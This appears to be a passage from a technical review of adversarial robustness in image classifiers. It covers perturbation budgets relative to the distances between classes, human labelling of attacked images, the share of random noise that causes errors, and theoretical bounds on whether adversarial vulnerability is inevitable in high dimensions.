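The usual view is that standard budgets are far too small to turn one object into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class. If the smallest such distance is D, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image is robust on these images at any budget below D/2. A change smaller than D/2 leaves the input less than D/2 from the original image and more than D/2 from every training image of another class.

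When the budget exceeds D/2, the conflict is unavoidable because the image halfway between the two closest images with different labels is in both of their allowed sets, and no classifier can give it both labels. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, place the start of this conflict at D, twice the correct value.

The table compares D/2 with common budgets. The first four distances come from the 2020 study of accuracy and robustness, and the traffic-sign distance comes from Risse and colleagues. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

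| Dataset | Smallest distance D | D/2 | Common ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.016 (4/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.016 (4/255) |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few images. SVHN included a duplicate with conflicting labels, which would have made D zero, and both datasets had one or two images that were mostly noise. The minimum distance also depends on the number of images compared, since adding images can lower it but never raise it. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images per dataset and found larger values for MNIST (0.88) and CIFAR-10 (0.27).

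On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reply holds up well by this measure. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is less than a third of D/2, and the margins are similar in other norms. Risse and colleagues found a smallest ℓ2 distance of 3.61, compared with a standard budget of 0.5, and a smallest ℓ1 distance of about 131, compared with a budget of 12. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes the least error that any classifier must make on a set of images, and its result is similar. On its CIFAR-10 task, this minimum error stayed at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

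Some budgets in the literature exceed D/2, half the smallest distance between classes, where conflicts begin. For MNIST in ℓ2, D is 3.03 and D/2 is about 1.5, yet Tramèr and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained at a budget of 2. They also cite CIFAR-10 defences designed for an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, above that dataset's D/2 of 27/255.

Staying below D/2 doesn't guarantee that an image's content is unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is below D/2 for MNIST, yet people still relabelled 21% to 26% of the altered digits. The measurements only cover images in the dataset. MNIST contains no half-erased or smudged digits like those the redrawing produced, and such an image can lie much closer to a 3 than any stored 5 does. So a change as large as the distance to the nearest stored image of another class is enough to alter the content, but a smaller change may also be enough.

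### What people see in attacked photographs

Asking people is a more direct test. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the WideResNet that tops the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of those images and were right about 64% of the time on average, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people were also right about every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

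Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fit. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

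These estimates are rough. All three people were on the research team, and tiny CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to label even without an attack, so the attack doesn't explain the whole shortfall from 100%. The 727 images, about 7% of the test set, are probably a better guide to how often the standard budget alters the content. That figure also applies to attacks on one very robust network, which apparently can be fooled only by adding features that people recognise too.

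Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested that idea on photographs from Restricted ImageNet. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, then showed people the altered images for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. Random changes of that size don't disturb human recognition, and attacks on the ordinary network barely disturbed it. But when the attacked network had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at the full budget of 30 didn't match the original class.

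They also ran targeted attacks, altering each photograph toward each of the eight other classes. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A tolerance-region confusion matrix for human observers would have large entries off the diagonal. Blending in a photograph of the target class had no effect at that budget, which shows how much the direction of a change matters to people too. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Brief viewing had been essential in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), where the attacks targeted networks without adversarial training.

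An ℓ2 budget of 30 is large by benchmark standards but small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Targeted attacks needed an ℓ2 budget of about 9 before people chose the intended class more than 10% of the time. The ℓ∞ benchmark budget of 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1 when every value in an ImageNet picture changes by the full amount. Doubling that budget to 8/255 would raise the length to 12.2, within the range where these attacks began to work on people.

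At larger ℓ∞ budgets, a perturbation can change which class people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also gives an anecdote for 8/255, in which a lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of classes and picked the attacker's label. Two images and a restricted list are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the larger CIFAR-10 study.

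Robust networks can still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that one robust ImageNet network assigned to one class and a second robust network to another. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The four networks used to make the pictures matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches each answer. The results from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

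### How researchers choose the budget

Most papers take their budget from earlier work. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the customary values, and found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at a single budget. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows one drawback of keeping the budget fixed. Networks trained with single-step attacks at a fixed 8/255 can become tuned to particular step sizes. In one example, accuracy collapsed against a single step of 2/255 but was high against one of 6/255. Varying the step size during training prevented this.

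When researchers give a reason for their budget, they often say the change should be invisible, but they disagree widely about what is visible. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets one ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, on the grounds that larger changes become visible, and another at 30/255, beyond which people would no longer recognise the class. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts voted on the largest imperceptible change in each norm and also chose 16/255 for ℓ∞. Yet in a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected most perturbed images from 4/255 upwards and more than 80% of them at 8/255. The kind of image and how people view it evidently matter a great deal. *Vision-Language Model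 Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255 without claiming it is invisible, and reports that by one measure of visual difference the attack alters a picture about as much as cropping it by two pixels.

Most robustness tests don't require the perturbation to be invisible. People can often see a change of 8/255, but on CIFAR-10 it seldom alters what the picture shows. A test of whether the classifier is right requires a budget small enough to preserve the image's content, and how small depends on the dataset. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is modest on MNIST, but it is larger than the smallest distance between two classes of German traffic signs.

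No single budget fits every image, even within one dataset. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that some images at a fixed distance from a photograph look plainly different from it, while others at the same distance take a long time to tell apart from it. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that length will fail to recognize the pineapple, and one trained for a smaller budget may still react to harmless changes.

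A better distance measure would remove this conflict if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example.

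## How much of the surrounding space is adversarial

A very small change can be enough to make the network mislabel an image, even if the image keeps its label under almost all random noise, including noise many times larger than that change. The smallest adversarial distance describes only the worst case. The typical case depends on the *adversarial share*, which is the fraction of the allowed set's volume that the adversarial region fills. This is also the chance that the network mislabels an allowed image drawn uniformly at random. In the two-input network at ε = 1, the share is 8.6%.

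### Why a larger budget can lower the share

A larger budget can lower the share by adding mostly correctly labelled images. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the volume of the allowed set grows as ε^d, and the share S changes at the rate

dS/dε = (d/ε) · (s − S)

where s is the error rate among images at distance exactly ε. The share rises when the network errs more often at the edge of the allowed set than it does on average inside, and falls when it errs less often there.

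When images have thousands of pixel values, nearly all the volume of the ball of radius ε around an image is close to its surface. For CIFAR-10, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of the radius. The adversarial share of the ball is therefore almost equal to the error rate at distances just under ε, and adversarial images much closer to the original hardly affect it.

### What errors in noise say about the nearest error

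Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether a network's error rate in random noise predicts how close its nearest error is. For a linear classifier with two classes, it does so exactly. Let the flat boundary lie at ℓ2 distance a from the image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−a/σ), so

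a = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This is the radius formula of randomised smoothing with μ in place of 1 − p.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 0.17 in three dimensions but 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier gets 99% of images right at a distance of 5.54, yet the nearest error is 24 times closer. To put the boundary beyond the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the error rate at this noise level would have to be below about three in ten million.

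With one flat boundary, the error rate rises steadily towards one half as σ grows, but with other shapes it can rise and then fall. If the wrong class fills only the gap between two parallel boundaries, at distances 0.2 and 0.4, the error rate is 2.3% at σ = 0.1, 16% at σ = 0.3 and 7.6% at σ = 1.

Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five of them, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most results, plotted as medians of 50 images, lay close to the straight line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD may have missed closer errors, so that network's true distances could be nearer the line.

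Individual images fit the formula less well. For one CIFAR-10 picture, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were labeled "frog". The formula puts the frog boundary at 0.115, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.159. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which doesn't match the 0.21% error rate.) For an ImageNet panda, the formula puts the "miniature poodle" boundary at 0.25, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.19. But an untargeted attack got the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, 38% of the noisy copies would be labeled "indri", so either noise often produces that label for this picture or the boundary bends away.

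MNIST is an exception. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, an adversarially trained network had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network rounding pixels to black or white, which makes its response highly nonlinear.

### The noise paradox

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same geometry and emphasise the opposite side of it: random noise is a very poor way to discover that an image is vulnerable. They draw changes uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r around an image at distance a from a flat boundary, and prove that the chance of crossing is at most

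½ · (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 3 in 10^28 when r is five times a, and one in ten million when r is ten times a. A random change typically has only 1/√d of its length in any one direction, or about 1/55 here, so noise must be tens of times longer than the smallest fooling change to cross the boundary regularly. The two papers are therefore consistent. In the example above, noise 24 times as long as the fooling change altered the label only 1% of the time.

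Their experiments used small networks that each distinguished two classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and two standard ImageNet networks. For every image that a simple gradient attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random changes up to some multiple of the attack's length. On CIFAR-10 test images, changes up to five times as long succeeded at least once for only 2.6% of images, and changes up to ten times as long for 41% (medians over nine pairs of classes). On ImageNet, where the input dimension d is much larger, changes up to ten times as long fooled a ResNet-50 at least once for only 2.5% of images. These figures count images on which any of the 2,000 draws succeeded, so the share of successful draws is far smaller, at 4.15% for one cat image and 0.2% for one aeroplane image.

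Even those two rates are much higher than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce. Putting them into the half-space formula gives distances of about 0.61 for the cat and 0.20 for the aeroplane, while the attacks' distances were 1.94 and 0.39. The attack tried only one direction per image, so it may well have missed closer errors. The boundary may also bend towards the image elsewhere. The noise could push pixels outside the valid range, so the rates do not exactly measure how much of an allowed set is adversarial.

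Sutton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A classifier is *ε-stable* at an image if no change up to length ε alters the label. It is *ε-stable with confidence υ* if a random change of that size leaves the label unchanged with probability at least υ. The confidence υ can be extremely close to 1 at an image where the classifier is not ε-stable.

A small margin between classes makes the vulnerability hard to find with random perturbations. In one model, each class fills half of a ball of high dimension d, and the flat faces of the two halves are parallel. Most points in each half-ball lie very close to its flat face. If the faces touch, random perturbations cross the boundary at a rate that doesn't vanish as d grows. If a fixed gap separates the faces, however small, the rate falls exponentially with d, although an attacker still needs only a short step to cross the gap.

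Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images gave moderate protection against attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Part of the conflict comes from how they measure vulnerability. Sutton and colleagues call an image vulnerable if their attack succeeds with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 5 or less, which is ten times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, so an improvement at 0.5 might not show up in their results.

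### Fifty directions out of one image

Paiton and colleagues tested whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many, which neither experiment above shows. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained at a budget of 0.5. For each image they searched for the shortest change that fools the network, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 changes. They also drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first n changes, for increasing n, and located the boundary along each.

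The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their label at various ℓ2 lengths along the first and tenth directions. (The paper multiplies these shares by each network's clean accuracy, which the table undoes.)

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
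| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, every image had at least ten mutually perpendicular changes no longer than 0.5 that fooled the network. The distance to the decision boundary grew less than linearly with the number of directions, and most of the growth came in the first few. The boundary usually stayed close between the search directions too, though in some images it was much farther away. These distances are somewhat too short on average, because Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. The directions they kept made up at least 40% of the total for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

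A single flat boundary can't produce this pattern. A perfect search would first find the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the boundary. Ten classes give at most nine flat boundaries around an image, and so at most nine directions, but the search found 50 for every image. The half-space model can therefore predict the distance to the nearest error fairly well but be wrong about the boundary's shape.

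Paiton and colleagues measured curvature using 50 images, with ten directions each, on networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial versions than between two test images. In the ordinary network, the boundary bowed away from the image on average. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places.

Adversarially trained networks had flatter, more distant boundaries, but the neighbouring classes were usually more varied. The researchers recorded which wrong class each of the 50 changes produced and computed the *entropy* of these classes, which is higher when the changes spread more evenly over more classes. After adversarial training, entropy rose for eight of the ten original classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and fell for birds and ships. In a larger WideResNet, it rose for only six of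 the ten, and the average increase was less than half as big. With ten images per class, the WideResNet result is weak. Higher entropy doesn't mean that the adversary can reach more classes at a given budget, because the neighbouring classes are also farther away.

Like any attack, this greedy search can miss shorter fooling changes, and a different first choice might have led to a closer set. Each image has at least 50 perpendicular fooling changes and possibly more, since the search stopped at 50 to save computation. On MNIST, the search did run out of directions, finding fewer than 30 for over 95% of images. The results also don't give the share of the surrounding space that is adversarial. A 50-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space has no volume, so the share would be undetermined even if the slice were full of errors.

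### Random noise inside an ℓ∞ budget

Random sampling can estimate what share of the space around an image is adversarial. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in a side experiment in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, a paper mainly about software testing. They took 600 correctly classified images for each of four CIFAR-10 networks and drew 2,000 uniform random changes per image at ℓ∞ 16/255. The networks mislabelled between 14.4% and 17.6% of the changed images. On 300 images, CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to captions, mislabelled 6.7% of the changed versions at 8/255 and 9.4% at 16/255.

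The CIFAR-10 figures are rough, because a second set of uniform draws in the same paper gave averages that differed by 6 to 12 percentage points. The contrast with attacks is still large. One of the four networks was a WideResNet-28-10, and the ordinary network of that design on the RobustBench leaderboard has 0% accuracy under attack at half the budget. The averages also don't show how failures are distributed across images. A rate of 16% could mean that every image fails 16% of the time, or that 16% of the images always fail and the rest never do.

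### Probabilistic robustness and counting

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the *probabilistic robustness* of an image in *PRBench* as the probability that the network labels it correctly after a random change drawn from a stated distribution. If changes are drawn uniformly from the allowed set, this probability is one minus the share of that set that is adversarial. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same idea and interprets the probability as the long-run fraction of random changes that preserve the label.

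The number of samples needed to estimate this probability doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If 2,000 random changes all leave the label correct, the share of changes that cause an error is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million error-free draws. For very small shares, statisticians can split the rare event into stages. They estimate how often the margin falls below a first threshold, then how often it falls below a lower one among samples that passed the first, and multiply the results. With six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

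*Counting* verification replaces the statistical confidence with proof. It determines how many images in the allowed set the network mislabels, or at least bounds the number. An ordinary robustness verifier determines only whether that number is zero, so it gives the same result for a network that mislabels one image in the set as for one that mislabels a tenth of them. A counting verifier can't check the images one by one, because a stored CIFAR-10 image can have about 10^3,780 allowed versions at 8/255. It has to prove whole blocks of the set safe or unsafe and add up their sizes, as the preimage methods do when they split the set.

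Across 229 models on seven datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness. In most cases, it improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose did. Those methods kept higher clean accuracy but protected less against attacks.

### Attackers and accidents

The rarity of errors doesn't matter to an attacker who can compute gradients, so the relevant measures are the smallest adversarial distance and robust accuracy. The share of changes that cause an error matters more to an attacker who can only submit random changes and see whether the label is wrong. If 0.2% of changes work, as for the aeroplane above, the chance that at least one of 2,000 attempts succeeds is about 98%.

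For accidental noise, the better measure is the share of the surrounding space that is adversarial. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level, which is more realistic than removing every adversarial example. The acceptable level depends on how often the network runs. A camera system that processes 30 frames a second, with independent noise in each frame and an error rate of one in a million, makes a mistake about every nine hours.

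The distribution also has to match the accidental corruptions that occur in practice. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on one kind of pixel noise from 62.8% to 81.8%, but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest simulated fog. Testing with uniform noise around each image would not have revealed either drop.

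## Whether high dimension makes vulnerability inevitable

The most robust CIFAR-10 network known fails on about a quarter of test images at the standard ℓ∞ budget. Some researchers have argued that no classifier could do much better, because in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly every image lies close to one that the classifier mislabels. Their argument relies on *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills a substantial fraction of the space.

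### How much a small expansion covers

The *ε-expansion* of a set contains the set and every point within distance ε of it. The images with d values between 0 and 1 form a cube, and those with an average value below 0.5 make up its darker half, A. If each value is drawn uniformly at random, the sum of the values has a standard deviation of √(d/12). Lowering every value by t reduces the sum by td, and this change has ℓ2 length t√d. An image whose sum is one standard deviation above the mean is therefore about 0.29 from A, whatever d is. Expanding A by 1 covers about 99.97% of the cube, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. Two random images are much farther apart, typically √(d/6), which is about 23 at CIFAR-10 size and 158 at ImageNet size.

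Other sets of the same volume behave similarly, because an *isoperimetric inequality* sets a minimum on how much a set of given volume grows when expanded. If a set fills at least half the cube, the points within ℓ2 distance ε of it fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 1 this is 99.4%. On a sphere of radius 1, no set covering half the surface grows less than a half-sphere. Expanding a half-sphere by 0.1 leaves at most 38% of the surface uncovered in 100 dimensions, and at most about one part in seven million in 3,072 dimensions.

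### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this geometry into a bound on classifiers. For a class c, the argument runs as follows:

1. The classifier gives every point of the cube a label, and the region it labels c fills at most half the cube. At most one class can violate this condition.
2. The other labels fill at least half the cube, so their ε-expansion fills nearly all of it.
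3. An image of class c is safe only if it lies outside that expansion. The safe points fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
4. If images of class c are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform static, at most U times that share of them are safe.

A random image of class c is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

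(The published theorem has 2π in place of π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. It is the same for images of every size, although a change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each value by 4.6 brightness steps in a CIFAR-10 image and by only 0.66 in an ImageNet image. The size of the region is the only property of the classifier in the formula, so better training could not avoid the bound.

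The argument does not apply to a classifier that can leave images unlabelled, because its labelled regions can be small. An adversary could still move images into the unlabelled region, which would make the classifier less useful.

The result is much weaker for ℓ∞. At a budget of 8/255, expanding a set that fills half the cube is only guaranteed to fill 53.1% of it. This figure can't be improved much, because a classifier may depend on a single pixel. The images in which that pixel is below 0.5 fill half the cube, and expanding them by 8/255 adds only another 3.1% of the cube.

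### How spread out a class must be

U is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the class is uniform static. At least half of that static would be misclassified without any attack, because the region labelled c fills at most half the cube. If two classes each fill their own half of the cube evenly, U is 2 for each, and the bound at ε = 1 is still 98.6%.

Real classes are far less spread out. If a class fills only a fraction exp(−ad) of the cube, U is at least exp(ad), and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches roughly √(ad/π). With d = 3,072 and an assumed a of 0.1, that threshold is about 9.9, compared with a standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This value of a is a mild assumption. It holds if every pixel value stays within a fixed 90% of its range, because 0.9^3,072 is about 10^−141.

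At a budget of 0.5, the formula gives a positive bound only if U is below 6.9. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper version, which uses the exact size of the region labelled c. For ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, it gives a bound of 94% for at least one class at that budget. The sharper version makes little difference when a class occupies an exponentially small part of the cube.

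A bound below zero doesn't show that a robust classifier exists. It leaves the question open.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness doesn't change if the ℓ2 budget also grows b-fold. This works because a classifier for small digits can label large ones after averaging each block, which shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε. A classifier for large digits can likewise label small ones after enlarging them. So dimension alone can't make the problem harder when the typical change per pixel stays fixed.

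Their experiments support this. With adversarial training, the robustness curve was about twice as wide for 56 × 56 digits as for 28 × 28 digits, and its width doubled again for 112 × 112 digits. CIFAR-10 images have almost as many values as 56 × 56 digits (3,072 against 3,136), yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which gives a lower U.

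### When a robust classifier can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They scale d-dimensional images to fit in a ball of radius 1 and call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an adversary with ℓ2 budget ε can cause errors on at most a fraction δ of images. If such a classifier exists, then for at least one class, a fraction 1 − δ of the images must lie in a set of volume at most C·exp(−dε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

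A robustly classified image lies at least the perturbation budget ε from the boundary of its class's region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. If the smallest ball containing the cube of valid images is scaled to radius 1, a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.018. The safe part is then less than 10^-24 of the region's volume.

Pal and colleagues call such a class *concentrated*. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer *localised*, because concentration of measure usually refers to spaces where probability is spread out and nearly all of it lies close to every large set.

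Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because all the classes could occupy the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Let S_k be a set that holds at least a share 1 − δ of class k. If at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets for other classes, some classifier misclassifies at most a share δ + γ of images under attack. This classifier assigns label k to everything within ε of S_k, except where these regions overlap.

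They also construct a case where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues fails. On a sphere of radius 1, one class lies within distance 0.1 of a point P, with its distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. The first class is infinitely dense at P, so the bound doesn't guarantee any adversarial examples. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes. An adversary with a budget of 0.01 can fool a classifier that uses this boundary on only about 10% of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

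The separation condition is the harder one to check for photographs. Risse and colleagues measured distances between stored CIFAR-10 images that are ample for a budget of 0.5, but S_k has to contain nearly all the images that could belong to a class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to test.

### How far errors spread in real datasets

A related argument starts from the images a classifier gets wrong. If these make up a share α of all images, an adversary can reach an error from every image in their ε-expansion. When every set of that size has a large expansion, every classifier with that error rate is vulnerable. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody state this argument in general form. It uses the error-region definition of success, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier.

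*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues (2018), gave an early example with two classes on concentric spheres. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all points on the sphere are within about 0.042 of a mislabeled point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres result as holding even for an optimal classifier. That can't be right for a classifier whose boundary is midway between the spheres, because every point is then half the gap away from the boundary.

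Experiments can test whether photographs behave like points on a sphere. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real datasets for a set of images of a given size whose expansion contains as few other images as possible. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, instead put the errors on one side of a flat boundary, chosen using the directions in which the images vary most. The table shows the share of test images in the error set and in its expansion.

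| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Error set, flat boundary | Its expansion | Expansion found with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% | 3.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.14% | 5.28% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |

A classifier that errs on 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images could thus, in principle, have 93.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best measured robust accuracy is 73.71%, and an ordinary network's is zero. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

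Their search also works well where the answer is known. For independent normally distributed values in 784 dimensions, it found a set that contains half the points and, when expanded by one standard deviation, contains 84.18% of them. The theoretical minimum is 84.13%.

The 93.7% figure assumes a hypothetical classifier that is correct everywhere except beyond one flat boundary, and training may never produce one. Real classifiers make different mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that errors on CIFAR-10 tend to fall on images whose labels people disagree about. Restricting the error set to such images cannot reduce its smallest possible expansion and may increase it, so the achievable robustness may be lower than 93.7%.

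### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid assuming that images are spread through the cube. They suppose instead that a generator turns a list of k independent normal variables into an image, and that moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images it can be fooled on within distance η is at least

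1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. A typical image, suitably scaled, has length of about √k or more, so 2L is a small change if k is large and the generator is smooth. The relevant dimension is k, the number of variables the generator uses to make an image, rather than the number of pixels.

The bound holds even when the adversary can only change an image into another that the generator can produce, so it also covers unrestricted changes. In principle, this restriction doesn't help the classifier much. Any classifier that withstands changes of size r within the generated images can be turned into one that withstands unrestricted changes of size r/2, by giving each input the label that the original classifier assigns to the nearest generated image.

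Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with a generator that had k = 100. On CIFAR-10, it implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of images by changes of at most 10% of the typical image length. In practice, changes of 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained network that often, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary one. On images of house numbers, the bound was 36%, while changes of 1.4% were needed to fool the most robust of the three networks tested. The theorem is consistent with these measurements but leaves most of the vulnerability unexplained. Part of the gap between the bound and the measurements may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness.

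The theorem applies to people as well as networks, so if small changes to photographs don't fool people, photographs can't come from a generator that is very smooth and has a very large k.

### Counting every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all possible images, so their result requires no assumption about photographs. If a class contains at most half of all colour images of s × s pixels, then a fraction of less than 2·exp(−2c²) of its images can keep their label under every change to 2 + c√3·s of their colour values.

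For 99% of such a class to be vulnerable, c must be 1.63. An adversary then needs to change at most 92 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image, or 633 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet-sized one. Each changed value can be set anywhere in the allowed pixel range.

The dependence on s is the best possible. Consider a classifier that checks whether the sum of all the values exceeds half its maximum. At ImageNet size, at least half the images in one of its classes withstand about 46 changes. No classifier can raise that number above about 325.

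Dai and Gifford's result holds for every classifier, including people. But almost all possible images are static, so a classifier could be vulnerable on 99% of the images it labels "dog" and still be robust on every photograph of a dog. Dai and Gifford relate their result to line drawings. Drawing the outline of a parachute on random static changes only a small share of the pixels, but a person can then see a parachute.

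### Networks with random weights

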